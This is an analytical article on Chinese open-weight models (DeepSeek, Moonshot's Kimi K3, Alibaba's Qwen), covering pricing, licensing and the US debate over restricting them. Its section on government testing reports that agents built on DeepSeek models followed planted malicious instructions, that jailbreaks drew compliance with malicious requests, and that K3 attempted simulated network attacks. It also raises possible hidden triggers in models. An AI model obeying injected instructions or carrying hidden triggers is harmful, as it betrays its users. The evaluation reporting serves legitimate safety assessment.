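Liang says DeepSeek publishes the same model that it runs for its customers, and that it would not release a weaker one while keeping a better one for its service. OpenAI and Meta both hold back their better models in this way. Liang is slightly more cautious about the future and says DeepSeek's strongest model will "probably" be open too, because he sees no clear benefit in closing it. His assurance is about the model DeepSeek hosts for customers, so it doesn't clearly cover one that DeepSeek might use only for its own research.

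Liang treats consumer products as a distraction. When R1 brought DeepSeek many new users in early 2025, the company kept the service running cheaply and made little effort to retain them or earn money from them. Liang compares the chatbot market to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon further down the road. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) describes the company's products as secondary outcomes of its AGI research, and Liang calls them by-products. But DeepSeek still needs some of them because, as he tells the investors, it has to support itself, unlike Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. He says that in the worst case it could live on API sales.

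### The route to AGI

Liang describes progress towards AGI as a staircase on which each step depends on the ones below. Language models are the base.

| Step | What it adds | Liang's view in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model works through a problem before answering | Already better than the best people at contest mathematics and programming |
| Agents | The model carries out longer tasks with tools | This year's step, which will also reach a limit |
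| Continual learning | The model keeps learning from experience | The next obstacle, with no working method anywhere |
| Self-improvement | The model develops its own successor | A gradual process that speeds up as AI helps with research |
| Robots | AI does physical work | The last step, with AI doing most of the development |

Liang explains continual learning with the example of a new employee. After two months at a company, the employee knows who "Xiao Wang" is and where to find him. A current model needs all of that context with each request, and nobody can write it all down. Liang thinks AI already outperforms people when it has complete context and instructions, but can't replace employees because it never gets them.

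The order of the steps is meant to save labour. A model that can learn continually would help DeepSeek's researchers build a self-improving one, which could then design the robots. Liang leaves out video generation and "world models", which simulate physical environments, because he does not think they raise the limit of intelligence at this stage. In 2024 he listed multimodality, the ability to handle images and sound as well as text, as one of DeepSeek's three main bets on AGI, but by 2026 he regarded it as a useful component, like web search. He also guessed in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but he gives no date in the transcript.

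Low cost matters at every step, because a lab with an efficient design can train a larger model or run more experiments on the same chips. Liang says the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help its staff build the one after it. If models come to do much of the research, cheaper inference will directly let DeepSeek do more research for the same money.

Openness is less closely connected to the pursuit of AGI. Liang describes continual learning as needing ideas more than chips. DeepSeek's researchers call this kind of work a lucky dip, because anyone can try and nobody knows who will find something. Publishing DeepSeek's models gives them to many more people who might find something, but most of those people work elsewhere. Sharing clearly makes sense if the aim is for AGI to arrive soon, no matter who builds it. In Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to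 Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026), the DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi says that the opponent in AI competition is "not other model developers but the passing time". But Liang usually talks about DeepSeek's own chance of building AGI, and publishing might lower that chance by helping a better-equipped rival build it first.

According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting. Investors asked mostly about chips, money and timing, so Liang may have concerns that he didn't raise. The omission is still striking for a company that plans to build self-improving AI and probably to publish its strongest model. Zuckerberg and OpenAI have at least stated conditions under which they would withhold a model, but Liang mentions none in the transcript.

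That summer more than a thousand employees of Western AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The organisers did not accept signatures from Chinese companies, kuber.studio reports, so DeepSeek's staff could not have joined.

### Hardware that pays for itself in ten months

Liang gives investors a simple rule for API prices. DeepSeek should earn back the price of a new server in about ten months. It expects to use the server for three to five years, so the total return is easy to work out:

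> Lifetime revenue ÷ price of the server = months in use ÷ months to repay it
>
> Three years: 36 ÷ 10 = 3.6
>
> Five years: 60 ÷ 10 = 6

The higher figure is revenue of six times the server's price, though Liang calls it a sixfold profit. Paying for the server leaves five times its price, which must still cover electricity, staff and research. The calculation also assumes that the server stays busy and that prices hold for five years. Elsewhere in the meeting, Liang estimates that Nvidia's chips have a useful life of five years and Huawei's at most three, so the lower return applies to Huawei hardware.

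The rule also shows how much hardware DeepSeek would need to support itself. If servers earn back their price in ten months, they bring in 1.2 times that price in a year. Liang thinks about $1 billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. Earning that much would take about $830 million worth of busy servers. He expected API revenue of a few hundred million dollars in 2026 if demand kept growing and DeepSeek could get the chips.

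He insists that he could charge more. Demand barely changes with price at current levels, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. For the same reason he sees little point in cutting prices further, although he agrees with an investor that there is room to. In 2024 he described DeepSeek's margin as small. Either its costs have since fallen much faster than its prices, or he was counting more of them in 2024.

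For Liang, the most important consequence of the rule is that open release doesn't reduce DeepSeek's revenue. Anyone may host its models, but he claims that no independent host could make money at DeepSeek's prices. The arithmetic supports only a weaker claim, since a host that needs twice as much hardware for the same work would recover its cost in 20 months, and one that needs four times as much would take 40. If servers last five years, a host could cover its hardware costs with up to six times as much hardware as DeepSeek. Liang estimates that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs are "several times" DeepSeek's, which would leave them with thin profits or none. He accepts that higher prices would change this. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, a host with costs 20 times as high as DeepSeek's could easily undercut it.

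DeepSeek has since made hosting easier for others. In October 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers, and on 2 December it added the production code for Huawei's Ascend chips. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) quotes an analyst who says that several parts of the full service, including the distributed cache, are still not completely public. DeepSeek reports that it could reuse cached results for 97.2% of the input it received. At that rate, the average request in its published measurements, 98,400 tokens long, would need fresh processing for only about 2,800 tokens. Other companies can build such caches themselves, but until they do, DeepSeek keeps a cost advantage over them even if they download the weights.

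### The 545% margin

An earlier figure from DeepSeek seems to confirm how profitable its API is. ChinaTalk writes that in early 2025 R1's API earned $562,027 on an average day, at a profit margin of 545%. DeepSeek never claimed to have earned that much. Its post on the subject covered one day at the end of February 2025, when its V3 and R1 services used an average of about 1,814 H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, those chips cost $87,072 for the day. DeepSeek then calculated what it would have received if it had charged R1's full price for every token:

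> ($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $87,072 = 5.45, or 545%

DeepSeek said in the post that its actual revenue was substantially lower because it gave much of the service away through its website and app, charged less for V3 than for R1, and offered discounts at night. The calculation also leaves out the costs of research, training and staff, and it gives profit as a percentage of cost. Companies usually report margins as a percentage of revenue, which would make the same theoretical profit 85%. The calculation is good evidence that the models were cheap to run, but it is of little use for judging whether DeepSeek made money.

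### Where the argument could fail

Liang's claim that the company content with less will win depends on customers being willing to switch. kuber.studio points out that the claim holds for commodities, but that Apple has kept high margins for two decades because its customers are used to its products and would lose a lot by leaving. AI models are fairly easy to switch between at present, since a developer can often send the same request to a different API. Liang seems to expect that to continue, and thinks the lasting differences between companies will be in cost, timing and, to a lesser extent, user experience.

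Continual learning could end this. A model that had spent two months learning how a company works would be as hard to replace as an experienced employee, because a cheaper competitor would have to learn it all from scratch. Liang's own example is a model that learns a particular workplace, though the blog notes that a developer could also use continual learning to improve one model for everybody. If DeepSeek built a workplace-specific model, it could charge far more than its ten-month rule allows without losing customers, and so could any rival that built one first. Open weights would give customers some protection, provided they could move their trained copy to another host.

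The second doubt is whether Liang chose restraint or had no alternative. DeepSeek had few chips and, until 2026, only High-Flyer's money, so it could hardly have outspent ByteDance on a consumer app. Underpricing its API also cost it less than it appears because, according to Liang, he could not buy as many chips as he wanted even when he had the money. He admits that scarcity determined the size of DeepSeek's models, but he doesn't apply the same reasoning to its business strategy.

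Scarcity can't fully explain this policy. Liang committed to cheap, open models in 2023, before DeepSeek had anything to sell, and kept to that after R1 made the company famous. A company short of money could also have raised its prices, closed its best model or charged other companies to host its models. Most likely he believed in the policy from the start, and scarcity made it easier to follow. A better test will come when DeepSeek has enough chips to compete for users and a model that customers can't easily replace.

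DeepSeek raised its API prices in August 2026, the month it moved V4-Pro from preview to general release. The increase may be consistent with Liang's rule, because if servers become more expensive, recovering their cost in ten months requires higher prices. Liang had told investors in May that chips were scarce and expensive. But if DeepSeek's costs had not risen, it was now recovering the cost of its servers in less than ten months, only three months after Liang had agreed that there was room for prices to fall.

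### Outside money and the December position

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, because its problem was access to chips. Its first funding round closed in June 2026 and raised just over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Sinocism (2026) lists 20 billion from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and 1 billion from a state AI fund, among others. The round valued DeepSeek at about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. If everyone bought ordinary shares on the same terms, the investors other than Liang together received only about 7% of the company, too little to force him to stop publishing its models.

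DeepSeek resumed the suspended second round within months. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that it raised nearly $16 billion in October, some of it from powerful state-backed institutions. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* puts the total at 105.5 billion yuan and says Tencent and CATL led the round. DeepSeek had published no details by 20 November, but according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), company registration records also list China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-controlled. In the transcript, Liang says even 50 billion yuan would not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones. DeepSeek has now raised three times that, and its new shareholders will eventually expect a return.

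So far the money has not changed DeepSeek's release policy. In October the company published an updated V4.1-Flash and its inference software. It has also become more active in products, and in November it launched paid services for web search, file reading and speech. In *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, 李 (2026) describes both DeepSeek and Moonshot as changing their tactics. None of this conflicts with open weights, but it suggests that DeepSeek no longer leaves applications to others as firmly as Liang proposed in 2024.

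The Chinese government may also affect whether DeepSeek can keep publishing its models. In October the commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think people overreacted to the draft, because it would automatically approve open-source technology. DeepSeek could carry on as before under those terms, but the ministry would have an approval procedure that it could tighten later.

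## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the American debate over Chinese open weights

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, wants a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to its models, whereas DeepSeek charges them nothing. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and within days it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had too few chips to serve them. It published the weights on 27 July. By then the Trump administration was considering ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models.

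### Kimi K2 and the $4.6 million figure

Moonshot's first model was closed. It attracted so little interest that the company decided to open the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a blog on technology and geopolitics. The research firm Sacra estimates that Moonshot also spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024. The company then cut that spending and relied more on other businesses to spread its models. After it published Kimi K2 in July 2025, American hosting companies such as Fireworks AI and Together AI offered the model to their customers. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Moonshot's annualised revenue had passed $100 million and its valuation had quadrupled in three months to $18 billion. Better models explain some of that growth, so it is hard to say how much openness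 contributed.

K2 has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token, and its architecture is much like DeepSeek V3's. Moonshot's main contribution was to the optimiser, the procedure for changing the weights at each training step. Most developers used AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Moonshot used Muon, which adjusts a whole table of weights together so that a few strong patterns do not dominate the change. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same prediction error.

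Training large models with Muon could make the attention scores, which determine how strongly one token influences another, grow without limit and derail the training. Moonshot's fix, MuonClip, checks the scores after each training step and shrinks the weights responsible for any score above a threshold. The company reported that it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in error.

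In November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons before answering. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that the model had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot replied in an online Q&A that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to state because much of it was research and experiments.

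The $4.6 million figure is believable for K2's pretraining alone. Training 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. If Moonshot's chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did for V3, this would take 2.4 million chip-hours and cost $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. The figure is probably too low for K2 Thinking, which also needed reasoning training.

### What changed in K3

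K3 activates 104 billion parameters per token, more than three times as many as K2, but that is still under 4% of the total. Nvidia, which also hosts the model, lists three main features of its design:

- Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache of earlier text with a memory of fixed size, which the model updates at each token. In a smaller experimental model from 2025, Moonshot used it in three layers out of four and cut the cache by up to 75%.
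- Attention Residuals change how layers pass on their results. Normally each layer receives the plain sum of everything the earlier layers produced. Here it learns how much of each earlier result to use. Moonshot reported that an ordinary design needed about 25% more training computation to do as well.
- Stable LatentMoE compresses the data for each token before sending it to the experts, so less of it has to travel between chips.

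Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company has not named the training chips either. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro and trained at V3's effective speed, pretraining would have cost about $33 million, seven times the estimate for K2. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

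K3 came close to the best American models. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5. It also came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, an independent test of office work by AI agents, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) puts at roughly 40% less than Opus 4.8. That discount is much smaller than the one that made DeepSeek's R1 famous.

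Moonshot improved the model quickly. On 23 October it launched K3.1 Pro, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with far more post-training, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 55 overall, up from K3's 44, and 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming tasks, up from 13%. The new model gained only five points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, also reports that Moonshot cut its prices by a third. The company promised to publish the new weights by 4 November.

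### Using other companies' chips

Moonshot doesn't have enough computing capacity to serve its customers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that publishing the weights lets the company "unlock all that extra compute capacity" other companies have already built. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese labs can get, but they do not stop an American cloud company from running a Chinese model on its own chips.

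Letting other companies host Kimi K3 costs Moonshot little while it is short of chips. If a customer leaves for another host, someone on the waiting list can take their place, and Moonshot's own servers stay full. It would lose sales only once it had spare capacity. Outside hosts also reach customers who would never send confidential files to a Chinese company's servers.

Few users can avoid these hosts by running K3 themselves. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, at about 4.5 bits each, so just holding them takes 20 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. On release day, OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, already offered K3 from seven providers. Willison (2026) found in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that most charged the same as Moonshot. One likely reason competition had not lowered the price is that Moonshot's licence entitles it to negotiate for a share of what large hosts earn.

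### From a label to a contract

Moonshot released K2 under a lightly modified MIT licence. A company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users, or earned more than $20 million a month, had to display the name "Kimi K2" in that product. Everyone else could use the model freely.

The K3 licence is stricter for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The old threshold was twelve times higher, and companies that crossed it had to add a label, not negotiate a contract. Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, and the requirement covers "any commercial purpose", so under a literal reading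 Amazon would need an agreement even to use K3 inside its own business. A bank or a carmaker that does not sell access to models would not need one.

Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to Outlook Business. At 30%, Moonshot would receive $4.50 of the $15 price for a million output tokens without supplying any chips. The talks were at an early stage. One unsettled question was how to audit the number of tokens each host serves, since Moonshot cannot monitor other companies' machines.

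K3 was much more expensive to train than K2, and Moonshot was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors would want to see revenue. Moonshot was also better known by then, which gave it more bargaining power with hosts than it had a year earlier, when most American developers had never heard of it and it was the side that needed a deal more. DeepSeek has raised far more money than Moonshot and has less need of such terms.

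The contracts also make Moonshot easier to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government ban Americans from using freely downloaded weights, because the law on economic sanctions exempts transfers of information. But a signed revenue-sharing agreement is a business transaction. The Commerce Department can block a transaction with a company from a hostile country if it considers the deal a security risk, and sanctions would forbid it outright. Interconnected points out that Moonshot took on this risk just as Washington was discussing such measures.

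### July 2026 in Washington

The Trump administration had considered acting against Chinese open models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on 20 July, describes four proposals from that year:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence.
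- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about the labs.
- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce officials drafted rules against Chinese open models under the department's powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who wanted light regulation stopped all four. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). By the time K3 appeared, some of the officials who wanted light regulation had left the government. Axios' sources considered an outright ban less likely than pressure through purchasing rules, the threat of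 blacklisting, and campaigns against companies that used Chinese models.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for companies that stole technology in this way. But both defended open models in general, and Kratsios called ordinary distillation vital. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests this distinction could let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open weights as such.

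### The industry letter and the retreat

Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter that Microsoft had organised. The first signers included Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Nvidia, which sells chips used to run open models. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signers by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI, though OpenAI signed later than most.

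The signers argue that open weights let small companies build on advanced models without training their own, stop customers from becoming tied to one supplier, and keep prices down through competition. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified copies are hard to trace. Like Zuckerberg, they answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also think relying on a few closed models is risky, because criminals can break into them and outsiders can't see when they fail. They ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

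The word "China" does not appear in the letter, so a signer could support it and still want to restrict Chinese models, which may explain OpenAI's position. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had urged the government to restrict Chinese rivals on security grounds. In a separate appeal, 179 AI companies addressed the dispute more directly, asking that American developers keep access to "open models already available worldwide", with proportionate safeguards.

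The Times also reported that the White House chief of staff, Bessent and the commerce secretary had spent weeks considering a ban. They discussed sanctions, the blacklist and a rule barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers. After the industry protested, they dropped these ideas for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Diplomacy may have mattered too, since Xi Jinping was due to visit in September and industry officials expected no harsh measures before then.

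In early August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reports that White House officials told AI companies the government would not safety-test open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release. The gap in testing is strange because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

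### What Congress and the agencies did next

By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would instead restrict government use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese AI models, or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December.

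Both proposals would affect many companies besides the Chinese developers. The coding company Cursor built one of its products on a Moonshot model, as AP (2026) reported in April, and the House bill would bar federal agencies from buying such software. The Senate's version also covers "derivative models", including those fine-tuned or distilled from a Chinese one. An American developer that trained a model partly on text generated by Kimi might have to prove that the model does not derive "substantially" from it, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Some contractors will probably avoid Chinese models altogether to be safe.

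The Commerce Department has been investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies used American chips they should not have had, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. If it finds that Moonshot did, the government would have grounds unrelated to open weights for blacklisting the company.

### What government testers found

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, and both sides of the debate can find support in its results. It downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, so the results describe the model itself, not the developer's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2's percentage scores with those of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and three American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

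| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School contest mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
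| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The Chinese models almost match the American ones in mathematics and science, where all the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. They are far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so no developer could have trained on the answers. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had earlier put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

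CAISI tested K3 together with Britain's AI Security Institute and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way through, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. K3's safeguards did not stop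 it from attempting any of these tasks.

These results were out of date within three months. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by further training the same base model, scored 64% on Artificial Analysis' index of hacking skills, up from K3's 41%. The July tests therefore measured how K3 behaved as released, but showed little about what someone could train the model to do, which OpenAI had tried to measure for gpt-oss. Few attackers could afford as much training as Moonshot, but a government could.

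### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction worry first about security. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. It also found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

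This evidence is weaker for newer models. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, although American closed models withstood CAISI's tailored attacks for longer. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused a practical task that involved building an attack, and it answered dangerous biology questions far more often than American models did. Harm of that kind does not support a ban on American use, because a ban would stop only people who obey it, and foreign criminals could still download K3.

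A buyer might also fear hidden behaviour. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that users of an open-weight model may not know what is in it or whether it sends their data home. Weights are only numbers and cannot send data by themselves, so a company that runs them on an isolated machine faces little risk of this. The risk is more realistic with agents, which can write code and use the internet. An outsider also can't prove that a model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which is a good reason to keep Chinese models away from weapons and power stations. The defence bill is fairly well aimed at that problem.

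Chinese models also follow Chinese censorship. Any developer that offers a model to the public in China must first show the authorities that the model meets their content rules, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated official Chinese positions more often than American models did. Open weights allow others to partly remedy this by retraining the model. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the new version. But retraining fixes only the subjects somebody thinks to check, and most users don't modify the models they use.

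The arguments about dependence and money mainly concern the future. American companies that build on Chinese models could fall behind if the releases stopped, although they would keep the versions they had. Cheap Chinese models also take sales from American labs, which need the money for research. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this especially unfair when a Chinese company has used distillation to avoid much of the cost of training. That complaint is about theft, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that it belongs before the International Trade Commission, which can already block imports made with stolen technology.

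### The case against a ban

A ban on hosting K3 would probably keep most American businesses from using it, while skilled and well-funded users would carry on. Opponents say a ban would not work, and Tom's Hardware reported that it is close to impossible to outlaw a file that anyone can download. This is true of small models, which run on a laptop, but less so of K3, which needs 20 expensive chips. Most people who use such a large model get it from a hosting company, and the government could order the large American hosts to stop offering it. Moonshot's contracts would make such an order easier to defend in court.

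A more convincing objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit most. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called them a duopoly that wanted the government to remove its competitors. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power. The security concerns may still be valid, but these commercial interests are a reason to ask for evidence from people without a financial stake.

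A ban would also raise costs. A company forced to switch from K3.1 Pro to Claude Opus 5.5 would pay about twice as much per token. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban in an interview on 21 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that companies such as Cursor had turned to Chinese models to save money. Meta's Muse Spark Open has since given them an American alternative, so a ban would cost them less than it would have in July. American hosts would also lose their share of what customers pay for K3, which would be at least 70% if Moonshot gets its 30%.

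Just Security proposes testing every highly capable model, American or Chinese, for risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. China already screens models before release, though for political content, so it could hardly call the principle unfair. The proposal works better for closed models, because if regulators later found a flaw in an open model and withdrew approval, hosts would drop it but existing copies would remain. Tests of open models would also have to cover what they can do after hostile fine-tuning, which CAISI's tests do not yet cover.

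### What Beijing gains

Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where Moonshot was showing K3. He also wanted to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI", by which he meant rich countries keeping the technology for themselves. Open models let China present itself as the generous side while companies, rather than the state, pay for the training.

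The government also gains influence abroad. China has too few advanced processors to serve the world from its own data centres, but foreign companies that host K3 supply their own hardware. Developers abroad then build their products around Chinese models and get used to Chinese tools. At home, large open models can help Chinese chipmakers, because buyers have more reason to choose Chinese chips if the best open models run well on them. According to Feng, Alibaba's cloud division and a computing platform that uses Huawei's chips both had K3 working by the day after its release.

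These benefits depend on the models being good, but not so good that Beijing would rather not share them. The commerce ministry's October draft rule on sharing frontier models abroad is the clearest sign that the government may want a say in their release. The draft gives open-source technology automatic approval, and DeepSeek has a good case for it because it uses the MIT licence. Moonshot has a weaker case because it avoids calling K3 "open source" and charges large hosts. A contract that lets Amazon or Microsoft serve K3 might therefore need approval in Beijing as well as tolerance in Washington.

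## Why Alibaba, Nvidia and Amazon pay for open models

Moonshot wants a share of what hosts earn because models are its whole business. Alibaba, Nvidia and Amazon earn most of their money from things other than models, and all three sell computing power. Nvidia designs the chips, and the other two rent out machines in their data centres. Each has trained large models and published the weights, partly because anyone who uses a free model still has to pay for a machine to run it. Meta did not sell computing power when it gave Llama away, and its reasons were different.

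### How a free model can pay for itself

Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. For example, people buy more ink when printers get cheaper, and free models can lead them to buy more computing.

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million developing a model. If it keeps the model closed, it expects to earn $120 million from customers after paying for the machines that serve them. If it publishes the weights, it loses that income, but free access leads users around the world to spend an extra $1 billion on computing. Half of that goes to the company, which makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar.

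> Profit from the release = extra spending on computing × the company's share × its profit margin
>
> $1 billion × 50% × 30% = $150 million

After development costs, the open model makes $50 million and the closed one would have made $20 million.

The case for releasing the model openly depends heavily on where people run it. If the company's share of the extra spending falls below 40%, it would earn more by selling access. Below a third, the open model doesn't cover its development cost. The case also fails if development costs too much. At $200 million, the company would lose money whether it released the model or sold access, so it should not train the model.

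The open model also has to bring in spending that the company wouldn't otherwise have received. A customer who switches from one model to another on the same cloud adds no revenue unless they use more computing. A company that has already rented out all its machines can't serve more demand, although it may be able to raise its prices.

A cloud company can also profit from models that another company paid to develop. In August 2025, Amazon began offering OpenAI's gpt-oss models to its cloud customers. A company therefore needs a reason to pay for its own open model instead of relying on existing free ones.

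### Alibaba's changing terms for Qwen

By August 2026, Alibaba had published more than 460 open models with over 3 billion downloads, and other developers had made more than 300,000 models from them, according to 钛媒体's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*. The free models introduce developers to Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and some of these developers later rent machines from Alibaba's cloud.

Until 2026, however, Alibaba sold its largest models, called Max, only as a service. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* dates this division to the first Qwen generation. The table shows the main changes.

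| Date | Model | Weights | Commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First Qwen models | Open | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| April 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428 | Closed | Alibaba's chat site and API |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed | API |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion weights | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 13 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion weights | Open | Hosts and makers of work assistants need an agreement above $50 million in revenue |
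| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion weights | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 26 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion weights | Open | Hosts and makers of work assistants need permission at any size |

Competition from Moonshot probably helped persuade Alibaba to open a Max model. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 within days of Kimi K3's launch and claimed that only Anthropic's Fable 5 was better, though Constantin (2026) noted in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* that Alibaba had shown no benchmark results. Alibaba published the weights 17 days after Moonshot published K3's. Once customers can download a rival model of similar quality, a developer earns less from a closed model, so it gives up less revenue by opening it.

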